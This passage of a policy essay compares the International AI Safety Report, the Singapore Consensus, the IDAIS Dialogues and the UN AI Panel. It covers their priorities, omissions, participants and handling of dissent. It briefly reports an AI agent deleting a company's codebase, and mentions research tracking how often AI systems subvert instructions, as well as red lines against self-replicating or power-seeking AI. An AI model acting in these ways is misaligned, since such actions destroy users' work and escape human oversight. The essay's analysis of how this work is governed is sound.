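| Predicting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 or 4 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
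| Tests of cyber capabilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |

The areas that respondents scored highest closely resemble the top of the comparison table. Six of the top ten were about better tests for dangerous capabilities, and monitoring agents came fourth. This is somewhat better evidence than another joint statement would be, because O'Brien and colleagues designed their survey before the first full edition of the Report was published. But the answers were anonymous, so some respondents may have helped write the other documents.

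The exact ranking deserves little weight. Three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it 5. If one of them had answered "neutral" instead, its average importance would have dropped to 4.33 and its promise score to 18.4, below the score of the fifth-ranked area. The result for monitoring agents is more reliable because nine people rated that area.

The survey is most useful for separating importance from feasibility. Respondents rated eight areas as highly important but did not expect $10 million over two years to achieve much in them. Some involved security engineering, such as controlling access to models, protecting the supply chain, and confidential computing, which keeps data hidden even from the owner of the machine that processes it. The others involved understanding models deeply, for example by extracting information that a model has learned but leaves out of its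 answers.

These results help explain the two patchy rows in the comparison table. Interpretability counts as deep understanding, so an expert can think it vital and still leave it off a list of near-term priorities. Confidential computing is one of the technologies used to verify commitments without exposing trade secrets. The Singapore contributors prioritise such verification but don't estimate its cost. The survey suggests that a small grant will not be enough, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger, coordinated programmes lasting two to five years.

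### Where surveys and negotiated texts differ

Predicting which abilities will appear as models grow scored highest of any area in the survey, but it is not prominent in the negotiated texts. The Singapore contributors discuss forecasting AI's capabilities and effects and think researchers neglect it, but they do not list forecasting capabilities among their priorities for policymakers. This may be because a forecast protects nobody directly. Governments can use it to see when they will need the other measures, so it is valuable to research funders but easy to leave out of a list of safeguards.

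The survey gives less weight to present harms. UNICEF estimates that 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in a year. The survey's definition of severe harm uses thresholds for deaths and economic damage, and does not obviously cover this abuse. The Singapore contributors give child safety its own list. Neither approach is wrong, but anyone who quotes the survey as a ranking of AI safety research in general should mention its definition of severe harm.

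In their survey, O'Brien and colleagues calculated how much the ratings for each area varied and listed the areas that divided experts most. The Singapore contributors say only that they disagree about how to order the items, so a funder cannot tell from their text which items are controversial.

O'Brien's team left out governance, so their results don't cover whether companies should have to accept audits or report incidents. Jonas Schuett and colleagues covered some of this in an older survey. In 2023, they asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about what the leading AI developers should do. On average, the experts agreed with all 50. About 98% at least somewhat agreed that developers should test for dangerous capabilities and let third parties audit their models.

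Support for audits was therefore strong before any of the four sets of documents existed, and individual experts were willing to recommend what the Report is only allowed to describe. But the respondents did not have to choose between the 50 practices or say who would pay for them, and agreeing on priorities is much harder than agreeing that a company should adopt a practice.

A 2026 consultation did ask for a ranking. According to Brookings, over 1,500 written submissions preceded a session at one of that summer's AI summits. Most groups put safety first. Only governments put capacity-building first, meaning the staff, skills and computing power that a country needs to use and oversee AI. The UN Panel discusses capacity-building at length and suggests, among other things, temporary postings for regulators. Countries without such staff may have nobody in government who can read an audit or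 investigate an incident.

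## What gets left out on the way to agreement?

The subjects that divide experts most tend to get the least space in these documents. None of the four main groups asks for a general halt to AI development, for example, and the UN Panel is not allowed to study military AI. Some subjects are left out because someone narrows a document's scope, while others appear in a weaker form, as a research task or a gap in the evidence.

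### Narrowing the scope

The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects in 2026 to focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, a change that Bengio says followed extensive consultation. They support the new scope by citing the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which governments linked "particular safety risks" to the frontier. The declaration would have supported the old scope just as well because, as they acknowledge, it also recognised AI's effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy.

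The old subjects still get brief mentions. Copyright, for example, comes up in a passage on why AI companies keep their training data secret, since secrecy can hide the use of unlicensed work. The passage is useful to a regulator who wants more transparency, but it doesn't help in deciding what a company owes an illustrator whose work it used.

The Singapore Consensus leaves out policy research, which sometimes means leaving out the main obstacle. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write that the largest barrier to marking AI-generated images and text is getting common standards into the applications people use. Their agenda covers research on better watermarks but not on which law would make companies adopt them. They acknowledge in their conclusion that better tools alone do little for public education, a fair distribution of benefits or checks on power.

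The General Assembly imposed the largest omission in the work of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The resolution that created the Panel limits its work to "the non-military domain", and the Panel applies this limit to chemical and biological risks as well. Its members can study a terrorist who uses AI to grow a pathogen, but not a government weapons programme that uses the same model.

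### Turning a rule into a research task

The Beijing statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety contained flat prohibitions, such as a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. In the first Singapore Consensus, Song and colleagues listed "developing technical 'red lines' or risk thresholds" among the areas for future work on testing. The 2026 contributors want researchers to define usable red lines for loss of control. The 2026 Report gives red lines one row in a table of ways to reduce risk, with a note that they are hard to agree on and enforce.

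Some of the scientists, including Bengio, helped produce both the prohibitions and the research agendas. They could reasonably want a ban and also want research on how to apply it, because a ban can't be enforced unless someone can measure whether it has been broken. So this change does not mean that they became afraid to call for bans. But a research task has no deadline, and no one can violate it. If a company trained a self-improving system next year, it would break the Beijing rule but would only make the research in the Singapore agenda more urgent.

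AI that speeds up AI research gets similar treatment. Someone who fears this most might want to limit how much AI research companies automate. The 2026 Singapore contributors instead want ways to track the automation, for example by measuring how research effort is divided between people and AI, how often AI systems subvert their instructions, and whether automated safety work keeps up with automated capabilities work. Any limit would need measurements like these, so the research is useful to people who want one. It is also useful to people who would oppose a limit whatever the measurements showed, so both groups can agree to it more easily.

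### Turning a dispute into an evidence gap

In 2025, Song and colleagues quoted the Report's summary of the disagreement over loss of control and concluded that this diversity of opinion "underscores a need for improved understanding" and better methods to build evidence and consensus. The contributors could all accept that conclusion without saying which experts they thought were right.

Deferring a question makes sense if evidence could answer it. The UN Panel's members list AI's effect on jobs as a gap, and say that economic forecasts differ largely because forecasters make different assumptions about how fast companies will adopt AI and how many new tasks it will create. Researchers will be able to check both assumptions against what happens.

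The members also list AI's use of energy and water, which there is no standard way to measure and report. Better data would settle only part of the dispute. A town could learn how many litres a new data centre will use, but it would still have to decide whether to give up that water.

The same is true of deciding how much risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues call this a key question in reducing risk and report that there is no established way to check a developer's answer before a release. Better estimates of the danger would not settle the question, so calling the whole problem an evidence gap wrongly suggests that scientists will eventually solve it.

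### Five contested subjects

The table shows how close each group came to five subjects on which experts or governments disagree.

| Subject | The Report (2026) | Singapore Consensus (2026) | The Dialogues (2023–2026) | UN Panel (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting or slowing development | Some companies' policies include stopping work on a model that becomes too dangerous | Racing "may be against the shared interests of people, businesses, and countries" | Shut down any system that crosses a red line | Some developers restrict models that exceed their own risk thresholds |
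| Legal liability | Whether existing law is suitable is "unclear" | Calls for "stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms" | Safety cases should cover the developer's accountability | Mentions court cases over deaths linked to chatbots |
| Concentration of power | Reliance on a few models "creates single points of failure" | Better tools do little for "checks on power in the AI ecosystem" | AI systems must not unduly increase their own power | Concentration "could enable authoritarian capture" |
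| Military AI | No section of its own; state-associated attackers use AI | Test whether vision models could help people misuse drones | AI must not help people design weapons of mass destruction | Outside the mandate |
| Probability of catastrophe | Describes the likelihood of loss of control in words | A major biological attack "may be possible within months or years" | Safety cases should be quantitative, but with no set figure | No figure for loss of control |

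Halting development comes up mainly as a step a developer might take with its own model. Bengio and colleagues summarise OpenAI's policy of halting further work on a model with "critical" capabilities until its safeguards are good enough, and a similar policy at Meta. These policies are conditional and voluntary, and each covers one company. People who think catastrophe is likely on the present course want a halt that applies to everyone. The Singapore contributors come closest to this with their warning about racing, but they qualify it with "if it involves cutting corners on risk management", so a company that believes it can race carefully has no reason to object.

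**Liability** gets its fullest treatment in the 2026 Report. Bengio and colleagues explain that victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and that responsibility is spread over the company that trained the model, the one that built the application, the one that deployed it and the user. In July 2025, an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase, which raises the question of who should pay. The Singapore contributors cite the case for a different purpose, as a reason to confine agents to controlled environments where mistakes do less damage.

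**Concentration of power** means different things in different documents. The UN Panel's members are concerned about companies and governments. They report that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%, and warn of damage to democratic accountability. The Beijing red line is about power-seeking by AI systems. In a foreword to the 2026 Report, an Indian minister lists concentration of power among the subjects the report reviews, but the report has no section on it. The report does discuss the widespread use of a few models, but as a technical weakness that lets one fault spread to hospitals, banks and schools at once. Even a model without such faults could give its owner too much influence.

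Probabilities are missing where they would be most controversial. For the 2026 Report, Bengio's team worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on forecasts of AI capabilities and used four OECD scenarios for progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. The team was willing to publish forecasts, but described the chance of losing control only in words. AI companies' safety policies also typically contain no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike those in aviation and nuclear power.

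### Does anyone else cover what was dropped?

The main defence of leaving things out is that different bodies can divide the work. Bengio and colleagues are partly right that their narrower scope complements broader assessments such as the UN Panel's.

| Subject dropped from the 2026 Report | What the UN Panel had done by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bias | Reported that current models discriminate against many people and cultures, and work well in only a few of the world's 7,000 languages |
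| Privacy | Warned that AI companions collect sensitive personal data on a large scale |
| Environment | Included it in a chapter, listed measurement as an evidence gap and planned a separate brief |
| Copyright | Named it neither in a chapter title nor among the planned briefs |

The handover also left a gap. The Report's narrower edition came out in February 2026, the same month the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members, and the Panel's first findings came out in July. In the meantime, a government that wanted a current international assessment of AI and privacy would have had to rely on the 2025 edition or look elsewhere.

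Policy research is harder to delegate. The UN Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to codes of ethics, but found little evidence of how well these work in practice. It plans a brief on this as well. The Singapore contributors are right that technical research needs good policy alongside it, but there is still little evidence about which policies are good.

Military AI gets the weakest coverage. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN weapons convention since 2014, but those talks are a negotiation, not a scientific assessment of military AI as a whole. Governments are making decisions without such an assessment, and the UN's own scientific panel can't advise on them. According to Brookings, for example, a US presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered that the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons be updated within 90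 days.

Another defence of the omission is that it protects the authors' credibility. Brookings reports that the Panel's co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. That is a good reason not to recommend a halt, but a poor reason not to discuss one. Bengio and colleagues describe the arguments about liability without telling any government to change its law. They could describe the arguments for and against a pause in the same way, including how anyone would verify one and what it would cost. Some governments might still see such a chapter as advocacy, which could damage the authors' credibility.

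The need for speed is a stronger argument for leaving subjects out, but it supports publishing them at different times, as the UN Panel plans to do with its briefs, more than dropping them. Each extra subject needs its own writers and reviewers, and can delay the rest. At the fastest rate the Panel's members cite, the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, so it would grow eightfold during a year of drafting.

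### What governments left out

Governments negotiate declarations at the same summits where the scientists present their work. The names of those summits show how priorities moved, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 to the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026.

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments including the United States and China warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The Paris statement included safety alongside other aims, such as widening access to AI and limiting its environmental impact. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign it. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

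Both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, in which governments treated secure and trustworthy AI largely as a way to build trust and spread the economic benefits, and relied on voluntary measures. The Indian minister had already set out the host's priorities in his foreword to the 2026 Report. He wrote that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness, and he called for fair access to computing power and data.

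Scientists usually preserve agreement by changing what a statement covers. Governments can do that too, but they can also refuse to sign, as two did at the Paris summit. The New Delhi summit got both to sign with a text that required little of anyone. A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that governments agree about the dangers.

By the summer of 2026, governments were also signing separate texts. Brookings reports that the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI, while 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. The G7 leaders did not mention their reporting scheme for AI developers in their summit texts, although work on it had continued until the month before. They did agree on coordinated measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on chatbots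 that adapt to the user's age.

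## Who is invited to agree?

The experts behind these documents are mostly computer scientists and AI policy researchers, and in nearly every case they were nominated or invited. Governments nominate the Report's advisory panel, Bengio chooses its writers, and organisers decide whom to invite to Singapore and the Dialogues. The exception is the UN panel, which anyone could apply to join, although governments then voted on the selection.

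| Document | How people get in | Who got in |
|---|---|---|
| The Report (2026) | Governments and international bodies nominate advisers; the chair chooses writers | 32 nominees, 33 writers and 24 senior advisers |
| Singapore Consensus (2026) | The organisers invite them | 14 steering committee members, 7 writing coordinators and 94 other contributors |
| The Dialogues | The founders and the Safe AI Forum invite them | A few dozen people at most, mainly Chinese and Western |
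| UN Panel (2026) | They apply, the Secretary-General recommends 40, and the General Assembly appoints them | 40 members of 37 nationalities |

### The Report's nominees and writers

Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one adviser for *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Nominees do not have to be scientists. In Bengio's 2025 edition, which lists each adviser's employer, roughly half of the 30 national nominees worked for ministries or other public bodies. Several others were professors, and Japan's worked for Sony. According to the official notice about Bengio's panel, members will also promote the findings in their own countries, which may suit an official better than a professor.

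The United States dropped out between the two editions. Its nominee in January 2025 was Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce, and that July the notice still named Abby Warren, a lawyer at the same department. The 2026 edition does not list the United States among the nominating countries. Bengio confirmed that US officials had commented on drafts but declined to back the final version. It is unclear whether they objected to the content or were avoiding international agreements.

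American researchers stayed involved, and nine of the 33 writers work at American universities. Another five work at universities elsewhere. Most of the rest work for research institutes, think tanks and nonprofits, some of which, such as SaferAI and Apollo Research, exist mainly to reduce risks from AI. People who choose that career probably take the risks more seriously than the average computer scientist, so the writers are not a representative sample of the field. The senior advisers have more varied backgrounds and include the economist Daron Acemoglu and the former European politician Marietje Schaake.

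None of the writers works for a leading AI developer, but companies can comment on a draft. The 18 that commented in 2026 included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No leading Chinese developer was among them, although Zhipu AI had reviewed the 2025 edition. Another 30 reviewers are listed under "civil society", a loose category that includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry.

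### By invitation only

Companies were more closely involved in Singapore. Casper and Mindermann list 94 contributors, ten of whom worked for large developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. The steering committee includes Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading American developers. Officials came from the EU's AI Office and the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes, among others.

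The participants came from 13 countries. About a quarter work in Singapore, whose government organised the meeting, and very few are from Africa or Latin America. This imbalance matters more for questions such as which harms deserve research money than for questions such as how to stop people from removing a model's safeguards.

The Dialogues are smaller still and have no outside nominators. IDAIS lists former Irish president Mary Robinson and Sam Bowman of Anthropic among the Venice signatories, along with four employees of the Safe AI Forum, which hosted the meeting. Organisers can reasonably sign a text they believe in, but their signatures add little evidence that it persuaded anyone else.

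### Forty out of 2,600

The UN's procedure was more open. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) required the Secretary-General to publish criteria, invite applications and recommend 40 people. No more than two could share a nationality or an affiliation, and none could work for the UN. Guterres, in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, said he had selected the 40 from more than 2,600 candidates. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office had reviewed the applications.

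The panel is by far the most international of the four groups. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists eight members from African countries, as many as from China, Germany, the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom combined. Most members are computer scientists, but the others include a journalist, a philosopher, a physicist, a physician and a specialist in children's rights.

The limit on nationality spreads influence less than it seems to, because many members work abroad. Only two are American, but six others hold posts at American universities and count as nationals of Iran, Italy, Latvia, the Philippines, Saint Kitts and Nevis, or Senegal. Two of those six are at Princeton, the most the rules allow. A Senegalese scientist at Princeton may well understand West Africa better than her colleagues do, but she works with much the same computers, students and funders.

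Governments also wanted to protect the Panel from the technology industry. Oweke doubts that they can, since four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. The UN's page lists people from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. According to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026), Guterres said all members would serve independently of any government, company or institution. It would still be awkward for members to assess their own employers' products.

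### Why did the United States vote against the Panel?

The UN General Assembly created the Panel without a vote in August 2025, but when it appointed the Panel's members on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a vote. The appointments passed 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The other 72 member states did not vote.

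Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the United States, argued that the UN had gone far beyond its remit and expertise in setting up the Panel, AP reported. She said her government would not give up authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also complained that the UN had not chosen the members transparently.

Supporters of the Panel answered mainly that countries need it. Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, said that these countries should have a fair say in how the world governs AI. Spain's representative argued that no state could build the necessary framework alone. Mexico's representative addressed the selection itself, praising it as careful and its result as balanced.

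The charge of overreach is weak against the Panel, which is allowed to summarise research but not to prescribe policy. The American delegation also objected to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The charge is slightly stronger there because governments discuss regulation, though they do not make binding rules.

The complaint about transparency is harder to dismiss. The Assembly's criteria include expertise, geography and gender balance, but the resolution doesn't specify their relative weights, so an unsuccessful candidate couldn't tell from it which one was decisive. Some supporters also wanted more openness. Britain voted in favour, but its representative urged the members to publish their rules for writing reports and handling disagreements.

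Ukraine objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov of Russia. Its representative said he had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. (Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank.) But the Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so a government could not reject one member without voting against the other 39. For the same reason, the 117 votes are hard to interpret as approval of any particular member.

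### The same names

Some people appear again and again. The table shows ten of them, and "both" refers to the 2025 and 2026 editions.

| Person | The Report | Singapore Consensus | The Dialogues | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair, both | Committee, both | Founder | Co-chair |
| Stuart Russell | Senior adviser, both | Committee, both | Founder | No |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Senior adviser, both | Committee, both | Founder | No |
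| Andrew Yao | Senior adviser, both | Committee, 2026 | Founder | No |
| Dawn Song | Senior adviser, 2025 | Committee, both | Signed at Oxford, Beijing and Venice | No |
| Xue Lan | No | Committee, both | Signed at Beijing and Venice | No |
| Zeng Yi | China's nominee, both | Contributor, 2025 | Signed at Oxford, Beijing and Venice | No |
| Stephen Casper | Writer, both | Writing coordinator, both | No | No |
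| Sören Mindermann | Scientific lead, 2025; adviser, 2026 | Writing coordinator, both | No | No |
| Kwan Yee Ng | Writer, both | Contributor, 2025; writing coordinator, 2026 | No | No |

The four founders also signed the London statement in 2026, according to Tsinghua University.

Overlap in authorship matters because a second document is useful confirmation only if its authors might have reached a different conclusion. If Bengio, Casper and Mindermann are wrong about how quickly AI agents will become dangerous, the mistake could easily appear in both the Report and the Singapore Consensus, and a reader who treated the two as independent would become more confident in it. How much to discount such agreement depends on how closely the authors' errors are linked, which is difficult to measure.

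Even the UN Panel, the most separate of the four groups, has at least six members who took part in the Report or the Singapore Consensus. They include Bengio, Ludermir and Schölkopf, as well as Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the Report; Hoda Heidari, who helped write the Report's 2025 edition; and Leslie Teo, who contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus.

That count also treats a co-chair as equal to everyone else. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argue that its emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk reflects the research interests of some of the Panel's most prominent members. They do not question anyone's integrity. Their complaint is that the Panel's members never explained how they ranked their topics, so readers cannot tell a considered judgment from the effect of who was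 in the room. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, since the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also covers farming, education and minority languages, which are not Bengio's specialities. (Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, so she is not hostile to the idea.)

### How wide is the range of opinion?

The range of people invited is wider than the table suggests. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier technologies did, have worked on both full editions of the Report, Narayanan as a senior adviser and Kapoor as a writer. At the other end of the range, the 2025 Singapore Consensus lists Malo Bourgon of MIRI among its contributors, along with a representative of ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI. Rumman Chowdhury, known for her work on algorithmic bias, contributed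 to both Singapore editions.

Bourgon is not on the 2026 list, and neither is anyone else from MIRI, though ControlAI is still there. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and has dismissed their fears of extinction, is not a contributor to either full edition of the Report or either Singapore edition. Neither absence means much on its own, because a list of contributors doesn't show whether a missing person was not invited, was busy, or thought the exercise was misguided.

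Readers also can't easily tell how much a single critic changed the text. Kapoor is one of 33 writers. If he persuaded the others to soften a claim, readers see only the softer version, and if he failed, his name still appears on a claim he may not believe.

### What does a name on the list commit someone to?

Contributing to a consensus report usually commits people to very little. Bengio and colleagues state that the 2026 Report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual writer or adviser, or even of Bengio, although he has ultimate responsibility for it. The contributors to the 2025 edition wrote that they still disagreed on several questions, "minor and major". The writers used the advisory panel's feedback only where they thought it appropriate.

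Governments commit to even less. Casper and Mindermann call the Report "backed by 29 national governments", which is easy to misread because the Report's disclaimer also covers the governments that supported it. A government can support the Report by nominating an adviser and still reject every finding.

The UN Panel's members go somewhat further by affirming "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with their findings, where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous". No member has to endorse every point. This commits the members to the report as a whole, but readers can't quote a particular sentence as the opinion of a particular member.

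Signing a Dialogues statement is the strongest commitment of the four, because signatories put their names to a short text containing specific requests. Even then, someone may sign because they support four of the five red lines and can accept the fifth.

The Singapore contributors took part as individuals and had several chances to comment on drafts, in writing and in person. The writers then tried to capture points of broad agreement. Bourgon's name on the 2025 list therefore shows that someone from MIRI was part of the discussion, but not that he thought the resulting research agenda would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

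## How are the texts drafted, and where does dissent go?

Most dissent leads to milder wording before publication, so readers cannot tell who objected or to what. The Report and the UN Panel each let some participants record an objection, but few seem to do so. One adviser to the Report did in 2024, and none of the UN Panel's 40 members did in 2026. The Singapore organisers mention no such option in their account of the process. None of the three groups states how many people must agree for something to count as consensus.

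### Who decides what goes into the Report?

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short document published in the February after the Bletchley summit, sets out the Report's rules. Bengio, as chair, has the final decision on its scope, who writes it, and its content, down to the wording. The expert advisory panel advises him and meets at least twice per report. The Report must also state clearly where experts agree, and acknowledge where and why they do not.

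By 2026 the drafting had several stages, which Bengio and colleagues describe:

1. A team of over 30 people, with two lead writers and three chapter leads under Bengio, writes the early drafts.
2. Outside specialists review those drafts.
3. The advisory panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society comment on a single combined draft.
4. The writers and Bengio consider the comments and use those they think appropriate.

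Nobody outside the writing team can block a sentence. Government nominees, AI companies and charities can all comment, and the writers can reject any comment. This protects the text from pressure but also hides much of the disagreement. The 2026 edition names its reviewers, including 71 informal ones, but has no section showing which of their objections the writers rejected.

It is less clear who would have the final say if the writers disagreed with Bengio. The 2026 edition gives the writers joint "full discretion" under his leadership, whereas the 2024 rules give him the last word. Those rules formally covered only the interim and first full editions, and the UK government says the January 2025 edition followed them. The official notice about Bengio's panel still referred to the rules in July 2025, so they probably also applied to the 2026 edition.

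The role of companies has changed more. Bengio excluded company input from the May 2024 interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest. He then asked companies and civil society groups to send evidence for the next edition, because companies had made most of the recent advances and did some of the research on reducing risk. By 2026, companies were commenting on the combined draft. Accepting the risk of conflicts of interest seems reasonable, since companies know things that outsiders do not and the writers can ignore their comments.

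### The Irish objection

When members of the advisory panel disagree about the text, Bengio and the secretariat first try to help them reach agreement. If that fails, Bengio decides. The panel then sees a near-final version, and any member who still disagrees can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, used this option in 2024. The interim edition has a page headed "Differing views", and both entries on it are his. In one, he objected that the tone was too negative. He accepted that the text described the future of AI as open, but feared that the language made the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken the text's effect on policymakers.

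In his other entry, he asked that later editions assess what generative AI does to education, democratic processes and the flow of information, and that they cover regulation as well as technical solutions. He also called the absence of human rights assessments a significant omission, and wanted later editions to explain how these assessments could reduce risks before anyone builds or releases a system.

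Both entries dispute emphasis and scope rather than a particular finding, perhaps because factual errors are easier to fix during drafting than tone. Seoighe was still on the panel for Bengio's January 2025 edition, so he did not lose his place by dissenting. His dissent had little lasting effect on the Report's scope, since Bengio's team narrowed it in 2026.

Only members of the advisory panel have this right, although many of the writers, senior advisers and outside reviewers know the research better than a ministry official does. A writer whose view on loss of control is rejected can resign, or stay and rely on the disclaimer that the Report may not represent any individual's views.

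The rule about explaining disagreement does not fill this gap, because it covers disagreement in the wider expert community, not among the writers. Bengio followed it fairly well in 2024 when he traced many disputes about risk to different expectations about what society would do to limit the risks, how well that would work, and how fast AI would improve.

The contents page of the 2026 edition lists no section for differing views, though an objection could appear in a footnote. The largest known disagreement that year was the United States' refusal to back the final version.

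### Broad consensus in Singapore

The Singapore writers drafted the 2026 edition by updating the 2025 one with research proposals from the Report and other recent lists of priorities. They sent the draft to the steering committee and to everyone attending the conference on 18 and 19 May, then revised it several times in response to comments before it came out in July. Bengio and colleagues describe the result as a synthesis of "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers".

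Their account mentions no vote and no minimum level of support. A proposal may therefore stay in the text because many people want it or because nobody objected strongly enough. Suppose 60 of 100 participants want more research on chips that verify commitments, 35 have no opinion, and 5 think it is a waste of money. The final text could contain the same sentence as it would if all 100 were enthusiastic.

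The organisers report "a high level of expert agreement" on priorities but give no figure for it. A show of hands on each item would have taken an afternoon and given research funders much more information.

### How the UN Panel signed off

The UN Panel's co-chairs explained their method to the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Members ranked seven working groups and joined the one that suited their expertise. A volunteer kept each group on schedule but had no extra say, and any member could read another group's drafts or attend its meetings. After a retreat in Madrid in April, a smaller group with at least one volunteer from each working group made the urgent editorial decisions.

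In Madrid the members also asked what would happen if one member's strong objection to a statement held up the whole report. They agreed that everyone would read the finished text and either sign off or refuse, and that the report would state any disagreement at the end. Bengio said that nobody had refused and that no member could veto the majority's view.

Forty signatures may show real agreement, but refusing to sign off on a whole report is a drastic way to object to one paragraph. Seoighe's option was milder because it let him record a complaint without rejecting the text.

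Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, said that 40 scientists who have to agree "build toward the center", and that governments would get "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Bengio, whose account differed slightly, said the members sometimes kept to points on which a sufficient majority agreed. He did not say how large that majority was.

How to read the report depends on whether its text needs unanimous or majority support. Suppose 10 of the 40 members think a certain disaster is unlikely, 20 think it is about as likely as not, and 10 think it is likely. If everyone has to agree, the text can say little more than that the disaster is possible. That would be a floor, as Ressa said. If a majority is enough, the text can say that the disaster is at least as likely as not, even though 10 members disagree.

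### Other ways to handle disagreement

The IPCC has the most elaborate procedure. Its authors meet repeatedly in working groups and try to reach what Bommasani calls reasoned agreement, without voting. If they can't agree, they express the uncertainty in standard terms and may describe alternative interpretations that smaller groups support. He also reports that both authors and outside reviewers can have dissenting comments attached, a broader right to dissent than the Report gives.

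The IPCC uses two kinds of standard terms. Confidence terms run from "very low" to "very high" and depend on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree about it. Likelihood terms express probabilities, with "likely" meaning at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "unlikely" at most 33%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. A government therefore knows roughly what "likely" means in an IPCC report, but not when Bengio's writers use it.

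A scale for AI would need more steps at the low end than this one has, or a statement could print the range of its authors' estimates. In the forecasting experiment on AI risk, the concerned group's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe was more than 150 times the skeptics', yet both groups could sign a sentence calling the catastrophe "unlikely".

Line-by-line approval of the IPCC's summary gives governments a stake in the result, but it also lets any of them hold up a sentence it dislikes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that an advisory council review the UN Panel's annual report and have the option of adding footnotes, so that political objections would appear beside the scientists' text instead of changing it. The initiative also suggested that working groups publish preliminary drafts of their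 own reports so readers could see what changed before the final version.

The simplest alternative is to keep only the statements that a set share of participants support. In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute invited AI researchers and others to Asilomar, California, to agree on principles for AI. The organisers drafted a list, revised it after small-group discussions, and then surveyed the participants. They kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% supported, so no more than a tenth of those surveyed withheld support from any one principle.

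But a high threshold encourages vague wording. For example, people who expect very different futures can all support the principle, one of the 23, that there is no consensus about the upper limits of AI's capabilities and we should avoid strong assumptions about them.

In a Delphi study, participants rate statements anonymously, see a summary of everyone's ratings and reasons, and then rate them again, often for two or three rounds. Anonymity helps when a group includes someone as eminent as Bengio, whom a junior member may not want to contradict in a meeting. The final spread of ratings also shows how much disagreement remains. The main drawbacks are that people may drift towards the average just to finish, and that whoever writes the statements decides what the group can disagree about.

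A US Supreme Court justice who disagrees with the majority can publish a full opinion alongside theirs. Seoighe's entries, by contrast, are a few sentences long, cite no evidence and get no reply from the writers. A full minority opinion would be most useful on a subject like loss of control, where a skeptic could say which step of the argument fails. A single dissenter might get as much attention as 39 colleagues, especially from a government looking for a reason not to act. Printing the number of members behind each opinion would reduce that risk.

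### The critique by Tucker, Dignum and colleagues

A week after the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its report, Tucker and colleagues argued that the report's authors had not shown they were independent. Their most serious complaint is that the report smooths over disagreement. The General Assembly mandated the Panel to document where scientists disagree as well as where they agree, but the report presents a "broad consensus". Tucker and colleagues think disagreement among 40 experts from many fields is normal, and that showing it is much of the reason for having such a panel. The report does not explain how the members settled disputes or what happened to minority views.

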